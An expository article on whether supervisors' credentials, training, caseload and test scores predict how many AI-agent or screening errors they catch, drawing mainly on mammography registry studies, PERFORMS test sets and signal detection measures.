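# Credentials for people who supervise AI agents, and whether they predict catching errors

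## What a credential certifies and how catching errors is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as driving a car or changing a code base. Its supervisor is the person who watches, approves, corrects or stops it. A credential is formal evidence that someone is fit for a role. It can be a licence, a certificate, a required course, a minimum caseload, a passed test, or a hospital's permission for a doctor to perform a certain procedure (a hospital privilege). Laws and employers increasingly expect supervisors to hold a credential. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for supervisors with enough training and authority, as Andrews explains in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

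Such rules assume that people who hold the credential will notice more of the agent's errors than people who don't. Testing this assumption requires a way to count the errors caught. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, so presence alone is not enough. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms.

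### The supervisor's job

Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist checking an AI reading of a lung scan in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. The software classes the scan as cancerous or clear, and the radiologist agrees or overrules it. The radiologist is unusually well placed to supervise because they see the same image as the software and have years of practice reading such images unaided.

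A remote assistant, who advises a driverless vehicle from elsewhere but does not steer or brake it, has less information. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. There was no crash, but the car had been right to stop and the assistant's answer was wrong.

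A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits eleven files, runs the tests and asks for approval. The developer, who took none of these steps, can read every change, skim the agent's summary or accept the work without checking it. Laux distinguishes a person "in the loop", who decides on each recommendation, from a person "on the loop", who watches a system that acts on its own recommendations. He thinks agents work too fast for anyone to oversee them meaningfully without help from software.

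### What a credential may certify

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) lists the usual requirements for a credential as education, experience and one or more examinations. A licence is the government permission required to practise an occupation, while certification is traditionally voluntary and marks a more advanced level. Both are meant to establish at least minimum competence.

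Courses and written examinations certify *knowledge*. Margolis and her co-authors point out that a candidate who picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test may still do something else in practice. It also matters which knowledge a supervisor of AI has. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role usually goes either to experts in the domain or to people trained in detecting AI failures, and a certificate in one of these fields is little evidence of knowledge of the other. Similarly, the economist Johannes Walter told Andrews that judges have extensive judicial training, but that there is little research on what would improve their judgement of AI advice.

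A driving test certifies *skill at doing the task*, since the examiner watches the candidate drive. *Hours or caseload* certify exposure to the work. They are easy to count, but a person can overlook the same kind of fault in thousands of cases if nobody points it out.

*Measured skill at finding errors* is the closest thing to the supervisor's actual job that a credential can certify. It is also the hardest to establish, and requires an examiner who already knows where the errors are. Laux describes an easier alternative, in which a company gives the overseer two sheets of instructions and ticks a box. He says that finding out whether the instructions work would require testing the overseer afterwards. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, likewise argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

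Finally, a credential may confer legal authority to intervene, which a supervisor needs to act on an error. Airline cockpits offer some evidence that rank matters as well as skill. For a 2010 study by Dismukes and Berman, Berman observed 60 ordinary flights and noted every departure from procedure, however small. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, compared with 12.1% for monitoring first officers, although both are qualified airline pilots. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, the study's report, suggests that a first officer may hesitate to keep correcting a captain for fear of creating tension. Captains also tend to have more experience, so rank probably explains only part of the gap.

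### Doing a task and noticing another's error

People who do a task well know what a good result looks like, which helps them check one. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, physicists and less experienced residents reviewed automatically generated radiotherapy plans that contained errors. Without a checklist, half the physicists and none of the residents noticed that coverage of the target area did not match the prescription. Yet only a quarter of the physicists caught a plan whose overall dose was too high or too low. With a checklist made for these plans, three quarters caught it, so their experience had evidently not prompted them to look for this error.

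Someone can be good at a task but bad at supervising it, partly because a person doing the task gathers the evidence personally, while a supervisor receives a result and has to look for signs that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues break this search into steps. The signs have to be available, and the supervisor has to notice them and then interpret them correctly. An excellent driver supervising a car from a desk in another state can fail at any of these steps. Monitoring also involves long periods when nothing goes wrong, and people are bad at staying alert through them.

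Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies in which this bias led to errors of omission (missing a problem that the machine did not flag) and commission (following wrong advice). They found it in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, a broad conclusion about the automation of the time.

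Gymnastics separates judging from performing more cleanly than most fields do, because its judges have their own licences. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, a review, describes a study by Pizzera and colleagues in which 35 judges assessed video clips of vaults. Judges with a higher judging licence assessed the vaults better and looked more at the gymnast's head and arms, while judges who had performed the vault themselves looked more at the legs.

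Seniority in a profession may help less than expected in catching errors. *Don't blink* reports a test in which 90 physicians read a radiology report containing an out-of-place passage, and 43 noticed it. Among senior faculty, 17 of 28 noticed, compared with 26 of 60 residents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small enough that it could easily have missed a real advantage for faculty. The kind of passage mattered far more. A quotation from a television show was spotted by 75%, but only 22% spotted a misplaced eye examination, which sounded medical.

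Researchers have studied the credentials of surgeons and radiologists most closely, but these doctors mostly do the task themselves. Evidence about them therefore applies to supervisors of AI agents only by analogy.

### Measuring who catches errors

The *detection rate* is the share of errors the supervisor catches. Radiologists call it sensitivity when the target is disease. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs the supervisor wrongly flags or overrides. The *base rate* is how often the supervised system is wrong.

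A detection rate means little by itself, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71. He did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many sound passages that reviewer also flagged. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

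Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong, a base rate of 2%. Supervisor A catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 correct actions. Supervisor B catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 16 | 4 | 98 |
| Supervisor B | 10 | 10 | about 10 |

About one in seven of A's flags points to a real error, compared with one in two of B's. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone catches errors when errors are rare. B makes 980 correct decisions out of 1,000 and A makes 898, but someone who approved everything without looking would also get 980 right.

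Which supervisor is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let M be the harm from a missed error and F the harm from a false alarm. The total harm from A's mistakes is then 4M + 98F, and from B's about 10M + 10F. A misses six fewer errors but raises about 88 more false alarms, so A is better only if a miss does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a developer's time, a missed fault has to take up more than about two and a half hours for A to be better. For a car passing a school bus, the ratio is surely far higher, so A is better. If a miss does less harm than a false alarm, it would be better to have neither supervisor.

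The break-even point depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the agent improves until only 2 actions in 1,000 are wrong, and both supervisors catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as before, a miss has to be about 150 times as harmful as a false alarm before A is preferable. The better choice of supervisor may therefore change as the agent improves.

Checking also takes up the supervisor's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a checking task in which one lookup takes 3 minutes, a complete check takes nine lookups, and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). A complete check therefore takes 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time overall only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. At the 2% error rate in the example above, it would take more time than it saves.

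A and B can also be compared on how well they tell correct work from errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists use this theory to study how people spot faint signals in noise. It separates two quantities that the detection rate combines. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes them as the ability to distinguish signal from noise, written d′, and the amount of evidence a person wants before deciding.

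In the standard version of the model, d′ is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve. That gives 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 for A and 0 + 2.33 = 2.33 for B. B is therefore a slightly better judge than A, and misses half the errors because B is more reluctant to flag. At A's false alarm rate of 10%, B would catch about 85% of the errors under this model. A credential test that scored only the detection rate would rank A first, and a training course could raise its graduates' detection rate just by making them more willing to flag.

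### Why it is hard to show that a credential works

*Predictive validity* is how well a credential or test score forecasts later performance in real work. The obvious way to estimate it is to compare people with and without the credential, as studies of doctors have done. Margolis and colleagues report that board-certified internists in the United States are five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones. Another study they cite linked treatment by a certified internist or cardiologist to 19% lower mortality after a heart attack.

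These differences are large, but certification is voluntary. Doctors who seek it may have been more careful to begin with, or may work in better hospitals, in which case certification did not cause the differences. That may not matter to an employer who only wants to pick good people, but it should matter to a legislator who wants to make everyone take the course, because the course might do nothing for those who would not have chosen it. Randomised trials would settle this, but Margolis and colleagues note that they are rare in medical education. Where licences are compulsory, even comparing doctors with and without one is impossible, because those who fail never practise.

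When everyone in a job holds the same credential, researchers can only compare the holders' scores, which creates a problem called restricted range. If a test separates good supervisors from bad ones and an employer hires only the top tenth, the people hired all have similar scores. Their scores then barely predict who among them will do better, so the test looks useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) shows how this leads researchers to underestimate validity when they have outcomes only for the applicants who got in.

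Statistical corrections for a narrow group can correct too much. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, an association of work psychologists, summarises an argument by Sackett and colleagues that many validity studies test current employees who were not selected with the test in question, and that correcting the results as if they had been inflates them. A weak correlation among licensed supervisors may therefore reflect a bad test or a narrow group, and one cannot tell which from the correlation alone.

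The hardest part of measuring a detection rate is establishing how many errors occurred. If the four errors that supervisor A missed never come to light, the company's log will contain 16 errors and 16 catches for A. It will contain 10 of each for B, so both supervisors will appear to have caught everything. Missed errors could realistically stay hidden, since in the flights that Dismukes and Berman checked for consequences, 89% of the deviations had no discernible outcome beyond a slight weakening of safeguards. They needed an observer in the cockpit to establish that the pilots had caught or discussed only 18% of all deviations. Earlier airline audits had put the figure for errors at 36%, and a simulator study had put it at 63%. Dismukes and Berman think their figure is lower partly because they counted very minor lapses, so the detection rate can depend heavily on what is counted as an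 error.

Because errors are rare, a supervisor's detection rate is also hard to estimate, even when every error comes to light. If a supervisor catches 10 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 27% to 73%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take nearly 400 errors, or more than 19,000 actions if 2% of actions contain errors.

Researchers measure error detection by deliberately placing errors, called seeded errors, in the work under review. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, put faulty radiotherapy plans into a department's weekly review meetings, and the doctors detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. A 2024 report from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart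 review*, recommends practice with simulated errors because a physicist may check several plans before meeting a serious problem. The method also suits work with AI tools. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested whether people relied too much or too little on an AI writing assistant by planting mistakes in the plans it presented with its drafts.

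Seeding errors tells researchers how many there are to catch, but makes the test somewhat less realistic. Litvak says that nobody knows how the mix of errors he planted compares with the mix in real papers. The mix affects the results. Seven of his 100 errors were missed by every AI system he tried, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. If he had only inserted mistakes, each error would have been caught by at least one system.

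## Screening records: do training and caseload predict which radiologists find cancers?

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. The reader, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images), either clears her or recalls her for further tests. Mammography has unusually good records of missed problems, because a cancer that one reader overlooks often grows until another doctor diagnoses it. Health authorities also set detailed requirements for readers, so researchers can compare readers' training and caseload with the cancers they find.

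### What readers need to qualify

As of July 2026, *Quality standards* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires mammogram readers to have a medical licence and either board certification in a suitable specialty or at least three months of formal training in mammography. They also need 60 hours of mammography education and must read at least 240 examinations under supervision within six months. After qualifying, they must read 960 examinations every two years and earn 15 education credits every three years. Those who fall below 960 must read more under supervision before working alone again. None of these requirements for individual readers sets a minimum share of cancers they must find.

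England's breast screening programme looks at readers' measured performance as well as their caseload. They must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, according to the programme's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*. They must also train at an approved centre. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, updated in September 2024, tells them to use their annual appraisal to discuss their recall rates and the cancers they found or missed.

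Older European guidelines also set a minimum of 5,000 a year. The current *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, from the European Commission's breast cancer initiative (ECIBC), suggest between 3,500 and 11,000 and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Australia's 2015 accreditation standards set the figure at 2,000. Most Canadian provinces use 1,000, up from 480, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*.

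An American radiologist can stay qualified on less than a tenth of the minimum caseload required in England. According to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, the English minimum began as expert opinion, with no evidence that it affected performance.

### How registries count missed cancers

A mammography registry stores who read each mammogram and whether that person recalled the woman. Researchers link these records to a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from across a region, to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a set period of the mammogram, often a year. Recalling a woman who turns out to have cancer counts as a catch, clearing her counts as a miss, and recalling a woman without cancer counts as a false alarm.

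Cancers found between screening rounds are called interval cancers. Some were invisible on the mammogram or grew afterwards, so even a perfect radiologist would appear to miss a few.

In *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists*, Barlow, Chi and colleagues linked 469,512 American mammograms to cancer records and identified 2,402 cancers, about five per 1,000 mammograms. Over about six years, the 124 radiologists read an average of 19 mammograms each from women with cancer.

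Individual radiologists are hard to judge because they see so few cancers. One who reads the American minimum of 480 mammograms a year will come across two or three cancers in that time, and perhaps 25 in ten years. If the radiologist caught 21 of those 25, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 65% to 94%, which covers both poor and excellent readers. Registry studies therefore pool many radiologists who share a characteristic, such as a fellowship or a high caseload.

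English studies have more mammograms per reader but weaker information about misses. The programme links screening histories to cancer registrations, but the database researchers used to compare readers did not connect interval cancers to individuals. The researchers had to count cancers found per 1,000 women. This figure is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many cancers each reader missed.

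### Fellowships and years of experience

Elmore and colleagues (2009), in *Variability in interpretive performance at screening mammography*, linked a survey of 205 American radiologists to just over a million mammograms. The median radiologist caught 83.8% of cancers, and the middle half ranged from 74.5% to 92.3%. Some of this spread is chance. At five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, each radiologist had about 25 cancers to find on average. With so few, the middle half would have ranged from roughly 79% to 89% even if all the radiologists were equally skilled.

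Of the characteristics Elmore and colleagues examined, only a fellowship in breast imaging was associated with a higher detection rate. The odds of catching a cancer (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) were 2.32 times as high for radiologists with a fellowship as for those without one. Radiologists with a fellowship also recalled more healthy women.

Part of their advantage may therefore be greater willingness to recall. Suppose a radiologist without a fellowship catches 85% of cancers and recalls 9% of healthy women, close to the American averages of the time. Multiplying the odds of detection by 2.32 raises the detection rate to about 93%. Under the signal detection model described earlier, a reader with the same ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue would have to recall about 18% of healthy women to reach that rate, double the original share. Among 1,000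 women, five of whom have cancer, this reader would catch 0.4 more cancers and raise about 90 more false alarms.

Elmore and colleagues also found that fellowship-trained radiologists had higher overall accuracy, a measure that takes false alarms into account. So willingness to recall probably explains only part of the difference. The part that reflects better judgement may come from who applies for fellowships rather than from the training, as with voluntary certification.

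Records of how radiologists change over their careers also suggest that specialist training helps. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of American registries, followed 231 radiologists who read 1.6 million mammograms between 1996 and 2005. Radiologists without a fellowship improved fastest in their first three years, when their odds of a false alarm fell by 11–15% a year with no loss of sensitivity. Those with a fellowship showed no such learning curve and met the desirable targets in their first year of practice. A fellowship may therefore teach radiologists what others learn in their early years on the job, when they raise more false alarms. Radiologists in their first year recalled 33 women for each cancer found, compared with 24 after three years and 19 after twenty.

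Experience mostly seems to reduce false alarms. *Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that English readers with more than ten years of experience recalled 4.8% of women, compared with 5.8% for those with five years or fewer. Both groups found about 7.7 cancers per 1,000 women.

Fewer false alarms can also come from reluctance to call anything abnormal. *Challenging the assumption that experience- and training-related factors improve accuracy* (2026) tested 486 health workers in Tanzania on photographs taken for cervical screening. The more experienced and better trained workers called fewer images positive in every category, including those of real precancers, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more disease. These were test images rather than screening records, and judging cervical photographs is a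 different task from radiology, but requiring a course or a minimum number of years of experience could plausibly have the same effect on other supervisors.

Specialists also did better in a larger American study. Lee, Moy and colleagues, in *Radiologist characteristics associated with interpretive performance of screening mammography*, compared 1,223 radiologists on seven measures, such as recall rate and cancers found per 1,000 examinations. Breast specialists were more likely than general radiologists to be in the acceptable range on four of them, with odds ratios between 1.4 and 4.4. But radiologists in the Midwest were also more likely than those in the Northeast to be in the acceptable range on four measures, with odds ratios between 1.4 and 2.5. Skill alone is unlikely to explain this regional difference. Patients, local habits and the risk of being sued may all affect the figures,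 including the comparison of specialists with generalists.

Better equipment can help readers with and without specialist training. Imaging Technology News (2019) describes an American registry study of the switch from ordinary mammograms to 3-D ones, for which the regulator requires only eight hours of extra training. Specialists and general radiologists both improved, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Since everyone had to do the training, we can't tell from the records how much of the improvement came from it and how much from the clearer images.

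### Does reading more mammograms help?

The largest study of caseload, *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, covers 759 English readers and 6.1 million women screened between April 2014 and March 2017. Readers with a higher caseload found the same number of cancers but recalled fewer women:

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
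|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Someone who reads 10,000 mammograms a year recalls 13 fewer women per 1,000 than someone who reads 2,000, and finds no fewer cancers. Fewer recalls are a benefit, since a recall is frightening and takes up clinic time. But a minimum caseload might be expected to guarantee that readers find more cancers, and readers with high caseloads did not.

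Busier readers may miss fewer cancers. Two people read every English mammogram, so the second reader can catch a cancer that the first missed. First readers with 2,000 mammograms a year missed 0.97 of these cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.46 for those with 15,000. If first readers at both caseloads found the overall average of 7.55 cancers per 1,000 women, they caught about 89% of the pair's total at the lower caseload and about 94% at the higher.

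These percentages leave out cancers that both readers missed. The comparison is also unfair, because when two readers disagree, a third reader or a group decides, and a busy, respected first reader may be more likely to win the argument. If that reader missed a cancer and wins, the woman is sent home and these records never count the miss against the reader.

The link between caseload and recalls could also run the other way, since services may encourage their best readers to take on more work. The benefit may instead come from longer reading sessions, because there is reasonable evidence that false alarms fall as a session goes on. The English researchers had no information on individual readers' years of experience, training or feedback, so they could not adjust for these factors.

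They did not adjust for the women screened either, which can greatly affect recall rates. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026), which covers 192 English readers and 401,682 women, first readers recalled 9.6% of women attending their first screening but only 3.9% of those attending later ones. An unadjusted table would make a reader who saw many first-time patients look overcautious.

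Studies from other places disagree about the effect of caseload:

| Setting | Readers | Detection of cancer with a higher caseload | False alarms with a higher caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, ten years of records | 121 | Stable up to 10,000 a year, then tending to fall | Fewer |
| United States, 1996–2001 | 124 | Higher | More |
| United States, 2002–2006 | 120 | No clear difference | Fewer |
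| Scotland | 37 | No difference | No difference |
| Spain, test images | 21 | No difference | No clear difference |

The Norwegian researchers concluded that reading between 4,000 and 10,000 mammograms a year was best, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*. The Spanish result comes from *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, and the earlier American one from Barlow and colleagues.

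These studies disagree partly because they compare different caseloads. A Canadian study reviewed in *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* found that Quebec radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year were 32% more accurate than those who read 500 to 999. England has few readers with caseloads that low, so its records provide little evidence about them. If most of the benefit comes from the first thousand or so mammograms a year, a study of busy readers will find that caseload has little effect.

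Small samples are another reason. With 37 readers in Scotland and 21 in Spain, even a useful advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Caseload may also change how readily radiologists recall patients without making them better at telling who has cancer. Barlow and colleagues favour this explanation. In their data, radiologists with higher caseloads caught more cancers, but once the researchers took account of the threshold for recall, they found no link between caseload and overall accuracy. Busy radiologists could therefore catch more cancers in a programme that encourages caution, or raise fewer false alarms in one that discourages recalls, without being any more accurate.

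Studies also disagree on whether fewer recalls are harmless. One analysis of 11.3 million English screening tests found that recalling more than about 7% of women at a first screening, or 4% at later ones, added almost nothing but false alarms and a few low-risk growths. Another British analysis, of more than five million screenings, found about one fewer interval cancer (a cancer diagnosed between screenings) for every 80 to 84 extra recalls. If the second analysis is right, busy readers' lower recall rates may lead to more interval cancers. The 759-reader study could not test this because it had no data on interval cancers.

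A Dutch team measured the threshold more directly. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), 21 radiologists scored each woman from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion) during their normal work. The researchers followed 40,829 screenings long enough to include interval cancers, then used the scores to work out what each radiologist would have caught at a stricter or looser threshold. They found that recalling fewer women would have missed substantially more cancers, while recalling more would have found relatively few extra. The same method could show whether fellowships or high caseloads improve judgement, but it would need far more than 21 radiologists.

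The kind of work may matter as well as the amount. In the American records from 2002–2006, radiologists who did mostly screening caught a smaller share of cancers than those who did more diagnostic work, which means examining women with symptoms or an earlier suspicious result. Lee and colleagues found that radiologists who did diagnostic mammography were more likely to perform acceptably on five of their seven measures. Feedback may explain this, since radiologists who investigate suspicious findings learn which of them were cancer. In the Spanish test, radiologists who received feedback on their readings raised fewer false alarms but did not find more cancers.

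Diana Buist, who led the 2002–2006 analysis, recommended raising the American minimum to 1,000 or 1,500 screening mammograms a year and adding a minimum for diagnostic work (Kaiser Permanente Washington, 2011). The American rule still requires 960 examinations in two years and has no minimum for diagnostic work.

### Radiographers compared with radiologists

Radiographers take X-ray images, and most are not doctors. England has trained some of them to read screening mammograms since the 1990s. RSNA, a society of radiologists, explains in *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* that these radiographers complete postgraduate training in interpretation and go through the same quality checks as radiologists. This allows a rare comparison between people who do the same job with different credentials.

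Chen and colleagues compared 224 radiologists and 177 radiographers who read 1.4 million mammograms between April 2015 and March 2016:

| | Radiologists | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.84 | 7.53 |
| Women recalled | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.1% | 16.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The radiographers found 4% fewer cancers (p = 0.08), so a small real gap is possible. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* points to a gap of about 2% between radiologists and advanced practitioners, the largest group of radiographers who read mammograms, but this was not clearly different from zero either. The two studies overlap in time and cover the same screening programme, so they do not confirm each other independently.

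Consultant radiographers have more training than advanced practitioners and also lead the assessment of recalled women, but their reading was no better and, on recalls, slightly worse. Their odds of recalling a woman were about 10% higher than those of radiologists, and they found no more cancers. The researchers suggest that greater responsibility may make consultants more cautious, but call this a guess.

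These results suggest that a medical degree adds little to people's ability to read screening mammograms once they have been trained specifically to do so. The decision is narrow, comes up thousands of times a year and follows a standard procedure, so a course can concentrate on it. A medical degree may well matter more for choosing a treatment or handling an unusual case. In the English programme, suitably experienced radiographers have also been able to handle hard cases since 2016, by settling disagreements between two other readers, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016).

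However, the comparison does not show how much the special training contributes, because it included no untrained radiographers and services may have picked the most promising people for training. Chen and colleagues included only readers who took part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests readers on cases with known answers, and who agreed to share their records. Readers with poor records may have been less willing to share them.

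The larger English study left out all second readings, which are the readings most similar to supervision. In many centres, the second reader can see what the first decided, much as a supervisor sees an AI agent's output. The researchers excluded these readings because knowing the first opinion might have swayed the second. Their results therefore describe how well people find cancer for themselves rather than how well they check someone else's reading.

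### Predicting performance from a reader's background

Several characteristics together might predict performance even if no single one predicts much. Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, tested this on 905 radiologists and breast physicians, most of whom read for the Australian or New Zealand screening programmes. Each had read at least one set of 60 cases, 20 of them cancers. Their model used the readers' weekly caseload, hours, years of experience, fellowship training and other details, along with the difficulty of the set. To test it fairly, they predicted each reader's score with a version built from all the other readers.

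The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Unlike a detection rate, AUC does not go up just because a reader recalls more patients.

Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of about 0.6, so the model accounted for a little over a third of the variation in scores. Some of that was due to the difficulty of the sets rather than to the readers. Given one reader from the better half and one from the worse half, the model would rank them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 68% for a simpler model that used only caseload and set difficulty.

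Guessing at random would get 50%, so caseload has some predictive value, and other background details add to it. An employer could use such a model to choose whom to train or audit first. It would be much harder to defend as a condition for a licence, because it would get more than one in five of these pairs the wrong way round, and a rejected reader would have no clear explanation. Gandomkar and colleagues also raise the problem of explanation.

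The scores also suggest where a minimum caseload would help most. They rise steeply at the bottom and then flatten:

| Cases read per week | Average AUC | Cancer cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 62.5% |
| Fewer than 20 | 0.78 | 75.5% |
| 20–50 | 0.84 | 84.4% |
| 101–150 | 0.86 | 84.9% |
| More than 200 | 0.87 | 85.5% |

The top row is unreliable because only ten readers had no weekly cases, but most of the improvement comes before about 50 cases a week, or roughly 2,500 a year. A minimum near the Australian figure of 2,000 a year would capture much of that improvement. The American minimum is about nine cases a week, and readers in that range caught noticeably fewer cancers.

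In this study, readers with a fellowship correctly cleared 78% of the healthy cases, compared with 74% for those without, but the difference in cancer cases caught was small and not statistically significant. In Elmore's American records, by contrast, fellowship-trained radiologists caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. The same kind of credential may therefore go with different habits in different countries.

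These scores all come from test sets in which a third of the cases were cancers, compared with about one in 200 in the American screening records. Gandomkar and colleagues acknowledge that people may read differently under such conditions. Their model predicts who does well on a test, so its value to a screening programme depends on how closely test scores match performance at work.

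## Tests with known answers: do scores predict performance at work?

An American radiologist may read scans for years before seeing 20 cancers, but a test set can contain that many in 60 cases. The organisers know which cases are cancers, so they can count every miss and false alarm on the day of the test. If the scores match performance at work, a short test could replace years of waiting for records to accumulate.

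### How a test set is built and scored

All British breast screening readers must take part in PERFORMS, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). Two test sets come out each year, each with 60 cases chosen to include difficult cancers.

*Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly shorter test that 110 readers took in six countries. Biopsies had confirmed all the cancers, and a second clear mammogram three years later had confirmed the normal cases. A panel of ten radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, had also reviewed the cases. Readers rated each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a rating of 3 or more counted as a recall. The organisers did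 not score two breasts with harmless growths that the panel considered suspicious, presumably because recalling them would have been reasonable.

Readers immediately received the answer to each case, the panel's opinion and their own overall scores. They had not seen anyone else's decision beforehand, so this was not a test of supervision.

PERFORMS defines low scores relative to other readers' scores rather than by a fixed standard. It counts readers as outliers if they score below the middle half of the group by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half. In the six-country test, the middle half caught between 61.1% and 88.9% of cancers, so the cut-off was 19.4%. Three readers fell below it, but someone who caught only 4 of the 18 cancerous breasts would not have. The organisers offer outliers support and training. This rule can identify alarming scores, but it would be a poor pass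 mark for a licence.

The Australian scheme, BREAST, also uses sets of 60 cases, about 20 of them cancers. A set takes around two hours and earns credit towards professional development, according to *Radiologist Self-training*. Readers must mark where the cancer is, so BREAST can also score how often they find the right spot. Afterwards they can review their mistakes. *Look how far we have come* (Trieu, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2023) describes BREAST mainly as a tool for training and self-assessment.

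### PERFORMS scores and screening records

Readers in England are expected to compare their test results with their real-life data every year (*Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*). Yan Chen, who has studied PERFORMS for many years, led three studies that made this comparison nationally, using three years of records.

Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, matched the scores of 447 readers to the cancers they found and the women they recalled. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in an abstract from the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, matched 533 of the 582 readers who consented and compared the share of recalled cases that were cancers in the test with the share at work. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers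 on mammography*, compared the cancers 536 readers missed in the test with those they missed at work but a second reader caught.

| Readers | Test score | Performance at work | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 | AUC | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 0.19 |
| 447 | AUC | Share of women recalled | −0.06 (not significant) |
| 533 | Share of recalled cases that were cancers | The same share | 0.141 (Kendall's tau-b) |
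| 536 | Cancers missed | Cancers missed and caught by the second reader | 0.228 |

Readers with better test scores did somewhat better at work, but the correlation was weak: at 0.19, test scores account for less than 4% of the variation in cancers found. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 17 of every 100 readers in the bottom tenth on the test would also be in the bottom tenth at work, compared with 10 if the two were unrelated. Test scores also had no clear link with how many women the readers called back for more tests.

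Chen, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.141 (Kendall's tau-b) between readers' PERFORMS scores and their performance at work. Ignoring ties, this means that the reader who did better on the test also did better at work in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They call the correlation strong and conclude that PERFORMS accurately reflects performance at work, but with 533 readers, even a weak association can be statistically significant.

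The test may predict performance better than these figures suggest, because the screening records are unreliable. A reader who does the required minimum of 1,500 first readings a year finds about 35 cancers in three years, and chance would typically move that total by about six either way. If half the variation in the records were due to chance, a correlation of 0.19 with the records would imply one of about 0.27 with readers' true detection rates. Everyone in the studies was a working reader, and outliers had been offered help, so a narrower range of skill may have weakened the association further.

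Even so, these studies give little support for using a single score to decide who may work. They cover the same programme and probably many of the same readers, so they are not independent evidence. PERFORMS could still be useful as an early warning, because it can produce a low score within hours, while a poor record at work takes years to accumulate.

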